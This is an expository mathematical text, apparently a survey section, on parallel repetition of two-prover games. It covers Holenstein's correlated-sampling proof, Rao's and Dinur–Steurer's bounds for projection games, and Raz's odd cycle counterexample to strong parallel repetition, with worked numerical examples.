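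Take four copies. Suppose S contains only copy 4, the real question pair goes into copy 1, and the coins reveal x₂ and y₃.

| Copy | Alice's question | Bob's question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the real pair) | x₁, which only Alice knows | y₁, which only Bob knows |
| 2 | x₂, in R | y₂, which Bob must invent |
| 3 | x₃, which Alice must invent | y₃, in R |
| 4 (won) | x₄, in R | y₄, in R |

R also contains the answers a₄ and b₄. Alice is missing only x₃. She knows y₃, so she knows how likely each value of x₃ is. She also knows that her strategy, given the list (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), must produce a₄ in copy 4, which rules out some values. She draws x₃ from the remaining values. Bob draws y₂ in the same way, using x₂ and the requirement that his strategy produce b₄. Neither prover's calculation involves the question the other is drawing. The provers don't need to check that they won copy 4, because R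 contains the questions and answers that decide it.

The same reasoning covers any number of copies. Once R is fixed, Alice's questions that are still hidden from Bob are all in copies where Bob's question is public, and vice versa. The answers recorded in R restrict each prover's list separately. So if both provers hold the same R, drawn with the right probabilities, each can complete their own list privately, and the two lists will have the correct joint distribution.

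The provers cannot take R from a random string prepared in advance, because R has to depend on their real questions. In Holenstein's example, a win makes the sum of the n shared bits even. R contains the bit of every copy except j, so the sum of those bits must have the same parity as the bit in copy j. Choosing R is easy in this example because both provers can see that bit. In general, Alice and Bob each know something about copy j that the other does not.

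### Where the answer length enters

Alice can compute the distribution of R in a winning run given only her real question x, and Bob can compute it given only his real question y. For most choices of j, both are close to the distribution given x and y together.

To see why, suppose a coin is tossed for copy j, as for every other copy outside S, and it reveals y_j and hides x_j. Before conditioning on a win, the hidden questions in the n − m copies outside S are independent given the revealed ones, so the entropy count applies to them. The event is now that the provers win every copy in S and give the answers recorded in R. For most j, conditioning on this event barely changes the distribution of x_j given y_j. R therefore contains almost no information about x_j beyond what y_j already provides, so Bob can draw R from almost the right distribution without knowing x_j. The same argument works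 for Alice when the coin reveals x_j and hides y_j.

This is the point at which the answer length enters. A win in S has probability p, but a win accompanied by one particular list of answers can be far less likely. With m copies in S and ℓ bits per pair of answers, there are 2^(mℓ) possible lists. If they were all equally likely, each would accompany a win with probability p·2^(−mℓ), and the budget would be log₂(1/p) + mℓ. The proof shows, by averaging over the lists, that the budget is effectively no larger than this in the general case. Dividing by the n − m copies that share the budget and taking the square root gives the average distance

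e = √((mℓ + log₂(1/p)) / (n − m)).

Two copies of Feige's game show what goes wrong when the information from a win is spread over too few copies. Under the coordinated strategy, the provers win copy 1 exactly when x₁ = y₂. If the real pair goes into copy 2, then R contains x₁, which in a winning run equals Bob's real question, so Bob draws x₁ correctly. Alice does not know y₂, so she must treat x₁ as a fair coin, and her distribution is at distance 1/2 from the correct one. With thousands of copies, a single win and its recorded answers reveal little about most of the questions.

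R does not always need to include the answers in full. In Rao's version of the proof, R includes only Alice's answers in S. Once these and all the questions in S are fixed, whether the provers win depends on Bob's questions alone, so the hidden questions stay independent and Bob's answers do not weaken the bound. In an XOR game, the verifier accepts just two of the four possible answer pairs for each question pair, so one bit is enough to record which of the two occurred. Parnafes, Raz and Wigderson turned this idea into a general bound. A set of answer pairs is a rectangle if it consists of every combination of some of Alice's answers with some of Bob's. If the accepted answers for each question pair split into at most α rectangles, then log₂ α can replace ℓ. Holenstein replaces α with a quantity that can be smaller. When α is 1, the verifier in effect judges each prover's answer separately,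 and the bound improves to (1 − (1 − v)²/6000)ⁿ, which does not depend on the answer length.

### Drawing the same sample without talking

The provers now have to draw the same R, although each works from a slightly different distribution. Independent draws can differ even when the distributions are identical. For example, two people who each toss a fair coin disagree half the time. If the distributions are identical, the provers can guarantee equal samples by applying the same rule to a shared random number.

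When the two distributions differ slightly, the choice of rule matters. In one standard rule, the provers put the outcomes in order, draw a shared random number between 0 and 1, and each pick the first outcome at which their running total of probabilities exceeds that number. With only two outcomes, they disagree with probability equal to the statistical distance between their distributions, which is the least possible (Sudan, Tyagi and Watanabe, *Communication for Generating Correlation*, 2019). With many outcomes, they may never agree, even when the distance is small. Suppose Alice's distribution is uniform on the numbers 1 to 100 and Bob's is uniform on 2 to 101. The distance is only 0.01, but Bob's pick is always one higher than Alice's.

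Holenstein brought a better rule into the study of parallel repetition, and with it replaced a long stretch of the original proof. The technique is now called correlated sampling. Let Alice hold a distribution P and Bob a distribution Q on the same N outcomes, at distance δ. They can produce samples with exactly these distributions that differ with probability at most

2δ/(1 + δ).

Alice and Bob each have a copy of a board with one column for each outcome, all of the same width and of height 1. Alice draws a line across each column at the height equal to its outcome's probability under P, and Bob does the same with Q. Their shared random bits describe an endless sequence of darts that land uniformly on the board. Each player takes the column of the first dart that lands below that player's line.

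Each dart lands below Alice's line in column u with probability P(u)/N, so a dart she accepts is in column u with probability P(u), as required. The same holds for Bob and Q.

Alice and Bob agree if the first dart to land below at least one of the two lines in its column lands below both, because they then both take it. The total height below both lines is the sum over all columns of the smaller of P(u) and Q(u), which is 1 − δ. The total height below at least one line is the sum of the larger of the two, which is 1 + δ. So this dart lands below both lines with probability (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), and Alice and Bob disagree with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) = 2δ/(1 + δ).

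Suppose there are three outcomes, with these probabilities:

| Outcome | Alice's P | Bob's Q | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Green | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Blue | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The distance is 0.1. If the first dart lands in the green column at height 0.62, it is above both lines, so both players ignore it. If the next lands in the red column at height 0.45, Alice takes red because her line there is at 0.5, but Bob waits because his is at 0.4. If the third lands in the blue column at height 0.11, Bob takes blue, so the players disagree.

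The first dart below either line is below both with probability 0.9/1.1, about 82%, so by the lemma the players disagree at most 18% of the time. The true figure is lower, because a player who waits may still end up with the same colour. With probability 1/11 only Alice accepts that first dart, in red, and Bob later picks something else with probability 0.6. With probability 1/11 only Bob accepts it, in blue, and Alice later picks something else with probability 0.8. They therefore disagree about 12.7% of the time. If they drew their colours independently, they would disagree 65% of the time. Someone who knew both distributions could reduce disagreement to 10%, the distance between them, which is the minimum for any method.

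On the uniform distributions where the running-total rule failed, players using the darts disagree at most 2% of the time. This bound does not depend on the number of outcomes, which matters because R contains a question from every copy of the game and so has an enormous number of possible values.

In *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling*, Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues (2016) trace close variants of the method to Broder, who used one to measure how much two sets overlap, and to Kleinberg and Tardos. They also show that no other method beats 2δ/(1 + δ) across all pairs of distributions at distance δ, though the provers can do better for particular pairs, such as the colours above.

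Neither Alice's nor Bob's distribution for R is exactly the right one. Holenstein therefore adds an imaginary third player who knows both real questions, draws the right distribution on the board and watches the same darts, so this player's R has the right distribution. Alice's R differs from the third player's with probability at most twice the distance between her distribution and the right one, and the same holds for Bob. Otherwise, all three hold the same R.

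### Playing the single copy

The provers now have everything they need to play one copy of G with their strategy for n copies.

1. Alice receives x and Bob receives y, and they place these in position j. They draw R from the shared darts, Alice from its distribution given x and a win in S, Bob from its distribution given y and a win in S.
2. Alice invents her missing questions from x and R, and Bob invents his from y and R, each with private random bits.
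3. Each applies the strategy for Gⁿ to the full list and returns the answer in position j.

The constant 15 comes from adding up the errors. Averaged over the coordinates outside S, Alice's distribution for R is within 3e of the right one, and so is Bob's. Using the darts doubles each distance, so together they contribute 12e. The other 3e covers the difference between a real question pair from the verifier and the pair in position j of a winning run. Since the average error is at most 15e, at least one coordinate j has error at most 15e. In that coordinate, the provers win their single copy with probability at least Pr[W_j | W_S] − 15e.

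A single copy of the game has value v, so Pr[W_j | W_S] is at most v + 15e. If, conditioned on a win in S, the provers won every other coordinate with probability greater than v + 15e, they could use this to win a single copy with probability greater than v.

### Multiplying the factors

The rest of the proof builds a set S one coordinate at a time, starting from the empty set. Each step adds the coordinate that the provers are least likely to win given that they have won all those already in S. Let p_m be the probability that they win the first m chosen coordinates, so p₀ = 1. Their chance of winning all n copies is at most p_m for every m, so it is enough to show that p_m is small for one m.

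The aim is to multiply p_m by at most (1 + v)/2 at each step. This number lies halfway between v and 1, so the error term may be as large as (1 − v)/2. After m steps p_m should then be at most ((1 + v)/2)^m. If p_m is already below the target for step m + 1, that step needs no work. Otherwise p_m is at least 2^(−(m+1)), since (1 + v)/2 is at least 1/2, and so log₂(1/p_m) is at most m + 1. The numerator under the root is then at most mℓ + m + 1, which is at most 3mℓ once m is at least 1. The error 15·√(3mℓ/(n − m)) stays within (1 − v)/2 as long as

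m ≤ (1 − v)²·(n − m) / (2700·ℓ).

Holenstein stops at m = n(1 − v)²/(2925·ℓ), which satisfies this condition, so the provers win every game with probability at most ((1 + v)/2)^m. By a standard inequality, this is at most (1 − (1 − v)³/5850)^(n/ℓ), and rounding 5850 up to 6000 gives the theorem.

The cube of 1 − v appears because the number of useful steps is proportional to (1 − v)² and each step multiplies the probability by 1 − (1 − v)/2. Holenstein shows that the recursion itself gives nothing better, so more careful algebra at this stage would not remove the cube. A smaller exponent requires a stronger inequality for the single step, and such inequalities exist for projection games. The same outline works for provers who may use any no-signalling correlation, with changes to the sampling step.

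### How many copies the bound asks for

Take a game of value 0.9 in which each prover answers with a single bit, so ℓ = 2. How many copies bring the value below 1/2? If the chances multiplied, seven would be enough, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. In Holenstein's bound, (1 − v)³ is 0.001, and dividing by 6000 leaves about 0.000000167. The condition is

(1 − 0.000000167)^(n/2) < 1/2.

The exponent n/2 must exceed (ln 2)/0.000000167, or about 4.16 million, so the smallest n that works is 8,317,766.

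| Value of one copy | Answer length | Copies needed if the chances multiplied | Copies needed by the general bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 bits | 3 | about 530,000 |
| 0.9 | 2 bits | 7 | about 8.3 million |
| 0.9 | 20 bits | 7 | about 83 million |
| 0.99 | 2 bits | 69 | about 8.3 billion |

The number of copies grows tenfold if the answers are ten times longer, and a thousandfold if the provers' chance of losing a single game is ten times smaller. If the provers played each copy independently, the smaller chance of losing would require only about ten times as many copies.

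Some of the 8.3 million comes from rounding in the last stage of the proof, and using the inequality for a single step directly gives a smaller number. Fourteen factors of 0.95 multiply to about 0.49. At the last of these steps, thirteen coordinates are already in S, and unless the provers' chance is already below 1/2, the numerator under the root is at most 13·2 + 1 = 27. The error 15·√(27/(n − 13)) is at most 0.05 once n reaches 2,430,013, so about 2.4 million copies are enough. The argument multiplies factors for only fourteen of them. The rest share the budget, so that winning one copy gives little information about most of the others. *A Survey of Parallel Repetition and Projection Games* follows Rao's version of the argument, and its explicit constants give about 3.2 million.

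Each of these numbers of copies is enough for every game with the given value and answer length, but a particular game may need far fewer. For example, take the earlier game in which Alice guesses a bit that the verifier sends to Bob, but let the bit be 1 with probability 0.9. Her best guess is always 1, so the value is 0.9. As before, the chances multiply exactly, and seven copies are enough. The sharper bound for separately judged answers also applies, because the verifier looks only at Alice's answer, but even that bound gives 415,888 copies.

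## Better bounds for projection games

In a projection game, each answer from Bob leaves Alice only one acceptable answer, and this removes the answer length from the bound. Rao proved that if a projection game has value at most 1 − ε, then

val(Gⁿ) ≤ (1 − ε/2)^(αεn),

where α is a positive constant that is the same for every game. Researchers usually write this as (1 − ε²)^Ω(n), which is the same up to constants. It makes no difference whether the provers answer with one bit or a million. The dependence on ε also improves from a cube to a square, and the odd cycle game shows that no bound for all projection games can do better than the square.

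### Why only a few answers matter

In the general proof, the provers must agree on the record R, which includes answers from the m copies in S. The budget log₂(1/p) + mℓ allows for the worst case, in which the provers spread their answers evenly over all possible lists. Rao noticed that in a projection game, provers who did this would hardly ever win.

To see why, fix the questions in R, but not yet the answers. Alice's answers in S now depend only on her hidden questions and Bob's only on his, so the two lists of answers are independent. For each list Bob might give, at most one list from Alice wins all m copies. Call a list light if Alice gives it with probability below 2^(−h), and heavy otherwise. Whatever list Bob gives, the probability that Alice gives a light list that wins with it is below 2^(−h), so the provers win with a light list with probability below 2^(−h) overall. There are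 at most 2^h heavy lists, because their probabilities sum to at most 1.

Suppose S contains ten copies, Alice's answers are 100 bits long, and the provers win all ten copies with probability 1/1000. Alice has 2^1000 possible lists, so the general proof needs a budget of about 1,010 bits. With h = 20, the provers win with a light list less than once in a million runs. That is less than a thousandth of their wins, so the proof can discard them. At most 2^20 heavy lists are left, and the budget drops to about 30 bits. It would still be about 30 bits if each answer were a million bits long.

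The same change reduces the exponent of ε from 3 to 2. In the general proof, every copy added to S uses ℓ bits of the budget, so there are about ε²n/ℓ useful steps. In a projection game, the amount used is a multiple of log₂(1/p), which grows by only about 0.7ε when a step multiplies p by 1 − ε/2. The number of useful steps is therefore proportional to εn, and each one still shrinks p by the same factor.

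Rao's first version of the theorem, from 2008, required n to be at least of order log(1/ε)/ε². An anonymous referee showed how to drop this condition. If the provers could beat the bound on some small number n of copies, they could use the same strategy on r separate blocks of n copies and beat it on rn copies. For large r, this would contradict the version already proved.

With the constants in Rao's proof, about 2.25 million copies are enough to reduce the value of any projection game from 0.9 to below 1/2. Holenstein's general bound requires nearly four times as many, even for two-bit answers.

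### Verifiers who forgive some losses

So far the verifier has rejected a run if the provers lose even one copy. This is too strict when honest provers sometimes make mistakes. Provers who win each copy independently with probability 0.95 win all of a hundred copies in only 0.6% of runs. A more tolerant verifier might accept any run in which the provers win at least 85% of the copies. A bound on val(Gⁿ) is of little use to this verifier, because it limits only the chance of winning every copy.

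On average the provers win at most a 1 − ε fraction of the copies, but they might still win nearly all of them in some runs and very few in others, as they do in two copies of Feige's game.

Rao's concentration theorem applies to every two-prover game, not only projection games. For any δ between 0 and ε, the probability that the provers win more than a 1 − ε + δ share of the copies falls exponentially in δ³n/ℓ, at a rate that depends only on ε.

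The proof imagines a verifier who picks t of the n copies at random, where t is proportional to δ²n/ℓ. In the general proof, the inequality for a single step holds on average over the coordinates outside S, so a random coordinate does almost as well as the one the provers are least likely to win. Rao deduces that the provers win all t random copies with probability at most 2(1 − ε + δ/4)^t. However, in a run where they have won a 1 − ε + δ share of all n copies, t random copies are all wins with probability at least (1 − ε + 3δ/4)^t. The probability of such a run is therefore at most

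2·((1 − ε + δ/4) / (1 − ε + 3δ/4))^t.

For example, physicists use the CHSH game to test whether two devices share entangled particles. Without entanglement the provers win at most 75% of the time, and with it they can win about 85%. Suppose the verifier sends n copies in parallel and sets the pass mark at 80%. Entangled provers who play each copy separately fail with probability at most e^(−0.005n), which is 1% at about 920 copies. By the concentration theorem, the probability that provers without entanglement pass is exponentially small in n. But Rao did not try to optimise the constants in the proof, and it takes about 900 million copies to bring the bound below 1%.

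In projection games the answer length drops out of the concentration bound as well.

### Replacing Alice with a second Bob

In their proofs, Raz, Holenstein and Rao all track how much information a win reveals. In *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, Dinur and Steurer (2014) use linear algebra instead, and their proof needs far fewer copies for projection games.

They write Bob's strategy as a table q, in which q(y, b) is the probability that he gives answer b to question y. The game turns q into a table Gq for Alice, in which Gq(x, a) is the probability, when her question is x, that Bob's answer requires her to answer a to win. Each entry of Gq is a weighted sum of entries of q, so the game acts on q as a linear operator, or matrix. The matrix for two games played side by side is the tensor product of their matrices, so each of its entries is the product of an entry from one and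 an entry from the other.

Given Bob's table, Alice should answer each x with the a that has the largest entry. For example, suppose three equally likely questions to Bob can accompany x. Bob's answers to two of them require Alice to say 0, and his answer to the third requires her to say 1. The entries for x are then 2/3 and 1/3, so Alice says 0 and wins with probability 2/3.

Dinur and Steurer define the collision value ‖G‖ using a game without Alice. The verifier draws x as before, then independently draws two of Bob's questions that can accompany x and sends them to two separated players who both use Bob's table. The players win if their answers would require the same answer from Alice. In the example this happens with probability 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. The collision value is the square root of the highest probability with which the two players can win.

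For a given x, let M be the largest of Alice's entries. The two Bobs win with probability at least M², because each of their answers independently requires Alice's most likely answer with probability M. They win with probability at most M, because the sum of the squares of the entries is at most M times their sum, and their sum is at most 1. Averaging over x gives

val(G)² ≤ ‖G‖² ≤ val(G).

The second inequality depends on the projection property. If each of Bob's answers were compatible with fifty of Alice's, her entries for x would add up to fifty.

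Feige's game shows why the collision value is easier to work with. It is a projection game under Dinur and Steurer's definition, which lets the verifier reject some of Bob's answers whatever Alice answers. In one copy, ‖G‖² is 1/2, the same as the value. In two copies, the coordinated strategy wins when Bob's bit y₂ equals Alice's bit x₁, which happens half the time, but two Bobs with independent bits both match x₁ only a quarter of the time. Dinur and Steurer prove that in every projection game with a collision value strictly between 0 and 1, two copies have a lower collision value than one.

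### A quantity that multiplies

To handle any number of copies, they look for an upper bound on how well the provers can do when they play G alongside any other projection game H. Let q be Bob's best joint table for the two games.

1. Apply only the matrix for H. For each question y and answer b in G, this leaves a list of non-negative weights h(y, b, ω), where ω runs over Alice's possible question-and-answer pairs in H.
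2. Fix y and add the weights over b. The result is what some strategy for H alone would produce, so its length is at most ‖H‖. (The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, weighted by how often the verifier asks each question.)
3. Apply the matrix for G. The result has length ‖G⊗H‖, the collision value of the two games together.

After step 1, the game H matters only through the weights. Dinur and Steurer therefore define val₊(G) as the greatest length G can produce from any non-negative weights, with any finite set of values for ω, as long as the total in step 2 has length at most 1 for every question y. Dividing the weights h by ‖H‖ satisfies this condition, so

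‖G⊗H‖ ≤ val₊(G) · ‖H‖.

Applying this once for each copy of G shows that the collision value of Gⁿ is at most val₊(G)ⁿ. They also show that val₊(G⊗H) = val₊(G) · val₊(H).

A quantity that multiplies is useful only if it stays close to the true value of the game. Feige and Lovász earlier proposed such a quantity, but it can equal 1 even when the value of the game is close to 0. This cannot happen with val₊, because one can turn good weights into a real strategy for the two Bobs.

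1. For each ω and each question y, pick one answer b at random in proportion to its weight, and give it the total weight for that question. At least one set of picks does as well as the original weights.
2. Draw a random threshold between 0 and 1. For each ω, answer y only if its squared weight is above the threshold. This gives many partial strategies, each of which answers some questions and leaves others blank.
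3. Give both Bobs the same endless random sequence of partial strategies. Each Bob uses the first one that answers his question.

The last step reuses Holenstein's dartboard argument, with partial strategies in place of darts. It works because the length condition holds for each question. If the condition held only on average, the partial strategies might all cover the same small part of the game.

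In this conversion, if val₊(G)² = r, the two Bobs win with probability at least (1 − g)/(1 + g), where g = √(1 − r²). For r = 0.8, g = 0.6 and this bound is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. So if the two Bobs cannot win with probability above 0.25, val₊(G)² is at most 0.8. In general, if ‖G‖² is at most u, then val₊(G)² is at most 2√u/(1 + u).

### How many copies the formula needs

Since ‖G‖² is at most val(G), a projection game of value at most v satisfies

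val(Gⁿ)² ≤ ‖Gⁿ‖² ≤ val₊(G)^(2n) ≤ (2√v/(1 + v))ⁿ.

Taking square roots gives Dinur and Steurer's theorem:

val(Gⁿ) ≤ (2√v/(1 + v))^(n/2).

For v = 0.9, the fraction is 1.897367/1.9, or about 0.998614. Its 500th power is just under 1/2, so n = 1,000 copies are enough. The next table compares this with Holenstein's general bound.

| Value of one copy | Copies needed if the chances multiplied | Dinur and Steurer, any answer length | General bound, two-bit answers |
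|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | 135 | about 530,000 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 1,000 | about 8.3 million |
| 0.99 | 69 | about 110,000 | about 8.3 billion |

For values near 1, the formula is at most (1 − ε²/16)ⁿ, which is Rao's rate with a much better constant.

This bound is still poor when n is small. With ε = 0.01 and ten copies it gives 0.99994, worse than the 0.99 we already know from a single copy. For n much smaller than 1/ε², Dinur and Steurer prove a separate bound of 1 − Ω(√n·ε). Up to a constant factor, the provers are then at least ten times as likely to lose with a hundred copies as with one.

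The square on ε disappears for expanding projection games, in which a random walk on Bob's questions mixes quickly. Each step of the walk goes from one of Bob's questions to a random question that Alice might receive with it, and then to a random question that Bob might receive with hers. In an expanding game, good weights must be nearly equal on most questions, and a single ω is enough. The value of the repeated game is then at most (1 − Ω(ε))ⁿ, where the hidden constant depends on how fast the walk mixes.

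### Games that are already hard to win

The general proof gives weak bounds for games of small value. Each useful step multiplies the provers' chance of winning by (1 + v)/2, where v is the value of the game, and this factor is at least 1/2 however small v is. For a game of value 0.01 with seven-bit answers, Holenstein's bound is worse than the trivial bound of 0.01 until there are about 200,000 copies.

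Dinur and Steurer's bound for projection games has no such limit. When v is small, the bound is at most (4v)^(n/4), so it falls faster for smaller v. For v = 0.01, the exact formula drops below 0.01 at six copies and is about one in ten million at twenty. Dinur and Steurer used this bound to settle how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the set cover problem, assuming P ≠ NP.

Braverman and Garg (2014), in *Small value parallel repetition for general games*, proved a counterpart for all two-prover games. If the provers have s possible pairs of answers, and v is sufficiently small but at least 1/s, then for large enough n

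val(Gⁿ) ≤ v^(Ω(n·log(1/v)/log s)).

The condition v ≥ 1/s is mild, because if every question pair has some acceptable answers, provers who answer at random win with probability at least 1/s. When v is a fixed power of 1/s, such as s^(−1/10), the ratio of logarithms is constant and the bound becomes v^(Ω(n)). This is the best possible bound, apart from the constant in the exponent.

Their proof also turns a strategy for n copies into one for a single copy, but the provers no longer need to succeed most of the time. If the value of a game is one in a million, a strategy that wins once in a thousand attempts gives a contradiction. The provers can therefore tolerate distributions for R that are far from the right one. They raise their lines on the dartboard by a large factor, so that they can still sample outcomes they have badly underestimated. If each distribution is within log₂(1/η) bits of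 relative entropy of the right one, then with probability at least η^10 the provers agree on a sample, and in those cases no outcome is more than twice as likely as it should be. Here η can be a fixed power of v.

The answer length matters when the provers choose how many copies' answers to include in R. Including more answers weakens the link between the answers in the real copy and an overall win, so the provers can ignore the win when they answer. But each extra pair of answers can reveal up to log₂ s bits about the questions. The exponent in the theorem comes from balancing these two effects. In a projection game, the limit on what the included answers reveal does not grow with their number. The provers can therefore include answers from a constant fraction of the copies, which gives a bound of v^(Ω(n)) for any answer length.

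The explicit constants are again large. For v = 2^(−20) and forty-bit answers, Braverman and Garg's bound falls to v only at eight million copies. For a projection game of the same value, Dinur and Steurer's formula is below v at five copies. The general bound still has the right form, because Braverman and Garg adjusted Feige and Verbitsky's construction to find games with values tending to 0 that match it up to the constant in the exponent. For general games of value close to 1, a gap remains between the ε³ in the best upper bound and the ε² in the worst known example.

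It isn't known whether the linear-algebra method extends beyond projection games. In *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games* (October 2026), Braverman and Minzer say it is still unclear whether Dinur and Steurer's approach can recover the general theorems of Raz, Holenstein, and Braverman and Garg, or Rao's concentration bound. *An Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition via CSP Inverse Theorems* (November 2025), by Bhangale, Braverman and colleagues, gives a different analytic proof that covers every two-player game, but its bound is much weaker: 1/(log log … log n), with a fixed number of logarithms. Even with just two logarithms, to base 2, bringing this bound down to 1/10 would take 2^1024 copies.

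## The odd cycle game and the failure of strong parallel repetition

Provers who play n copies of a game of value 1 − ε independently win them all with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Rao's bound for projection games has ε² in place of ε, and Holenstein's general bound has ε³. The strong parallel repetition problem asks whether a plain ε would do, so that every game of value at most 1 − ε satisfies

val(Gⁿ) ≤ (1 − ε)^(Ω(n/ℓ)),

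without the answer length ℓ for projection games. The Ω forgives any constant factor in the exponent. Provers who play Holenstein's bit game in pairs halve the exponent, for example, and a strong theorem could live with that.

Ignoring hidden constants, (1 − ε)ⁿ drops below 1/2 at 69 copies when ε = 0.01, and (1 − ε²)ⁿ does so at 6,932. When ε = 0.001, the numbers are 693 and 693,147. The ratio between them grows as ε shrinks, so no constant factor can make up for the square. The number of possible questions also grows exponentially with the number of copies. If Alice has ten possible questions in one copy, she has 10^69 in 69 copies and 10^6932 in 6,932. If strong parallel repetition had held, the Unique Games Conjecture would have been equivalent to the hardness of a simpler problem about cutting graphs in two.

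Raz's *A Counterexample to Strong Parallel Repetition* showed that provers in games with one-bit answers can reduce the exponent by an arbitrarily large factor. Previously, nobody had proved a reduction of more than a factor of two for such games. His example, the odd cycle game, is a unique game, an XOR game, and a projection game, so the strong bound fails for all three classes. *No Strong Parallel Repetition with Entangled and Non-signaling Provers* (2009) gives a different counterexample for provers who share quantum entanglement.

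### Two colours on an odd ring

The odd cycle game is played on a ring of m nodes, where m is odd and at least 3. No colouring of the ring with two colours makes all neighbours differ, because if the colours alternate around the ring, the last node has the same colour as the first. The provers claim to have such a colouring. The verifier sends Alice a random node x. It sends Bob the same node with probability 1/2 and each of the two neighbours of x with probability 1/4. Each prover answers with a colour, 0 or 1. The verifier accepts if the colours match when the nodes are the same, or differ when the nodes are neighbours.

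The provers can agree on one edge, give both its ends the same colour, and alternate colours everywhere else. They lose only if the verifier asks about the two ends of that edge, which happens with probability 1/(4m) + 1/(4m) = 1/(2m), since either prover may receive either end.

The provers cannot win with probability greater than 1 − 1/(2m). One loop of questions goes from Alice's node 0 to Bob's node 1, Alice's node 1, Bob's node 2, Alice's node 2 and so on, back to Alice's node 0. If the verifier accepted every pair along the loop, the colour would change m times, an odd number, and so could not return to its starting value. At least one check on the loop therefore fails. The same is true of the loop that starts at Bob's node 0 and goes to Alice's node 1, Bob's node 1, Alice's node 2 and so on. The verifier makes each same-node check with probability 1/(2m), so if the provers fail one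 of these, they lose with at least that probability. Otherwise, they fail at least one neighbour check on each loop. The loops have no neighbour checks in common, and the verifier makes each neighbour check with probability 1/(4m), so the provers again lose with probability at least 1/(2m). The value is therefore exactly 1 − 1/(2m).

### Hiding the break

With n copies and a fixed break in each ring, the provers lose with probability close to n/(2m) as long as n is much smaller than m. Because the verifier may ask about a fixed break, Alice and Bob would each prefer a break on the far side of the ring from their own question. Their questions are at most one step apart, so they prefer breaks in nearly the same place, but they must choose exactly the same edge without communicating.

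Raz's strategy does this with the shared darts from Holenstein's proof. Write m = 2k + 1.

1. In each ring, Alice gives every edge a probability. The edge opposite her question gets the most, and an edge i steps away from that one gets a probability proportional to (k + 1 − i)². Bob does the same around his own question.
2. Each prover multiplies these probabilities across the n rings to get a distribution over whole lists of breaks, one break per ring.
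3. The provers use the shared darts to draw a single list each. If their distributions are close, they usually draw the same list.
4. In each ring, each prover colours both ends of the chosen break 0, alternates colours from there, and answers with the colour of their own question.

If the lists agree, the provers win every ring in which the break does not lie between their two questions.

Here are the weights, out of 44, on a ring of seven nodes numbered 0 to 6 when Alice receives node 0 and Bob receives node 1.

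| Edge | Alice, at node 0 | Bob, at node 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 9 | 4 |
| 3–4 | 16 | 9 |
| 4–5 | 9 | 16 |
| 5–6 | 4 | 9 |
| 6–0 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose both draw the edge 3–4. Nodes 3 and 4 get colour 0, and alternating from there gives node 0 colour 1 and node 1 colour 0. Alice answers 1, Bob answers 0, and they win. Each of them picks the edge 0–1, the only break that would make them lose, with probability 1/44. This probability is below 12/m³, so it becomes very small on larger rings.

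The statistical distance between the two columns is 15/44, about 0.34. For a single copy on a small ring, this is much worse than using a fixed break, which loses only one time in fourteen. The strategy is useful on long rings with many copies.

### Why the losses grow like √n

On a long ring, the distance between Alice's and Bob's distributions for one break is of order 1/m. If the provers threw separate darts for each ring, they could disagree on any of them, and their total chance of disagreeing would be of order n/m, no better than with fixed breaks. Raz's provers throw one sequence of darts for the whole list, so their chance of disagreeing depends on the distance between the two distributions over lists, which grows much more slowly with n.

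In *Rounding Parallel Repetitions of Unique Games*, Barak, Hardt and colleagues explain the difference with coins. If one coin always lands heads and another does so 99% of the time, the statistical distance between them is 0.01. After 100 tosses it grows to 0.63, because a single tail identifies the second coin. Two coins that land heads 50.5% and 49.5% of the time are also at distance 0.01, but after 100 tosses their distance is only about 0.08. Their expected numbers of heads differ by one, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about five.

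Raz's weights make the break behave like the second pair of coins, because a break that is likely for one prover is almost equally likely for the other. If each prover instead picked uniformly among the m − 2 edges that don't touch their own question, Alice could pick one edge that Bob could not. If her list contained that edge in even one ring, Bob could not have drawn the same list, so the distance would grow like n/m.

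The overlap of two distributions P and Q is the sum over all outcomes u of √(P(u)Q(u)). It equals 1 when P and Q are identical. For lists of independent draws, the overlap is the product of the overlaps for the individual draws. The shortfall, 1 minus the overlap, equals half the sum over u of (√P(u) − √Q(u))².

In the table, the square roots of Alice's weights are 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, and those of Bob's are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2. They differ by 1 on six edges and are equal on the other, so the shortfall is 6/(2·44), about 0.07. On a ring of m nodes, the square roots differ by 1 on m − 1 edges and each player's weights add up to more than m³/12, so the shortfall is below 6/m².

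Over n rings the shortfalls at most add up. About half the rings have neighbouring questions and the rest have identical ones, which contribute nothing. The average shortfall for the whole list is therefore at most 3n/m². The statistical distance is never more than the square root of twice the shortfall, so on average it is at most

√(6n)/m ≈ 2.45·√n/m.

The shortfall grows in proportion to n, so its square root grows in proportion to √n. Using the darts at most doubles the distance, so the provers fail with probability at most about 4.9·√n/m. Raz states the failure probability as (1/m)·O(√n), without specifying the constant. A general theorem for XOR games by Barak and colleagues improves the constant to about 4.4.

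With 10,000 copies of the game on a ring of 1,001 nodes, provers who use fixed breaks win every copy with probability (1 − 1/2002)^10000, about 0.7%. For Raz's strategy, the average distance is at most 0.245, so the provers draw different lists at most 39% of the time (2·0.245/1.245). The chance that a break falls between the two questions in any copy is below one in 10,000, so the provers win all 10,000 copies at least 60% of the time. When their lists differ, they are likely to lose many copies at once. Losses bunch together in the same way in Feige's game, but on a much smaller scale.

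| Nodes in the ring | Chance of losing one copy | Copies at which fixed breaks win less than half the time | Copies at which Raz's strategy still wins at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.005 | 140 | about 190 |
| 1,001 | 0.0005 | 1,388 | about 18,500 |
| 10,001 | 0.00005 | about 13,900 | about 1.85 million |

When the ring is ten times longer, fixed breaks last for ten times as many copies and Raz's strategy for a hundred times as many. For rings of fewer than about 75 nodes, including the one with ε close to 0.01, this estimate is too crude to show any gain.

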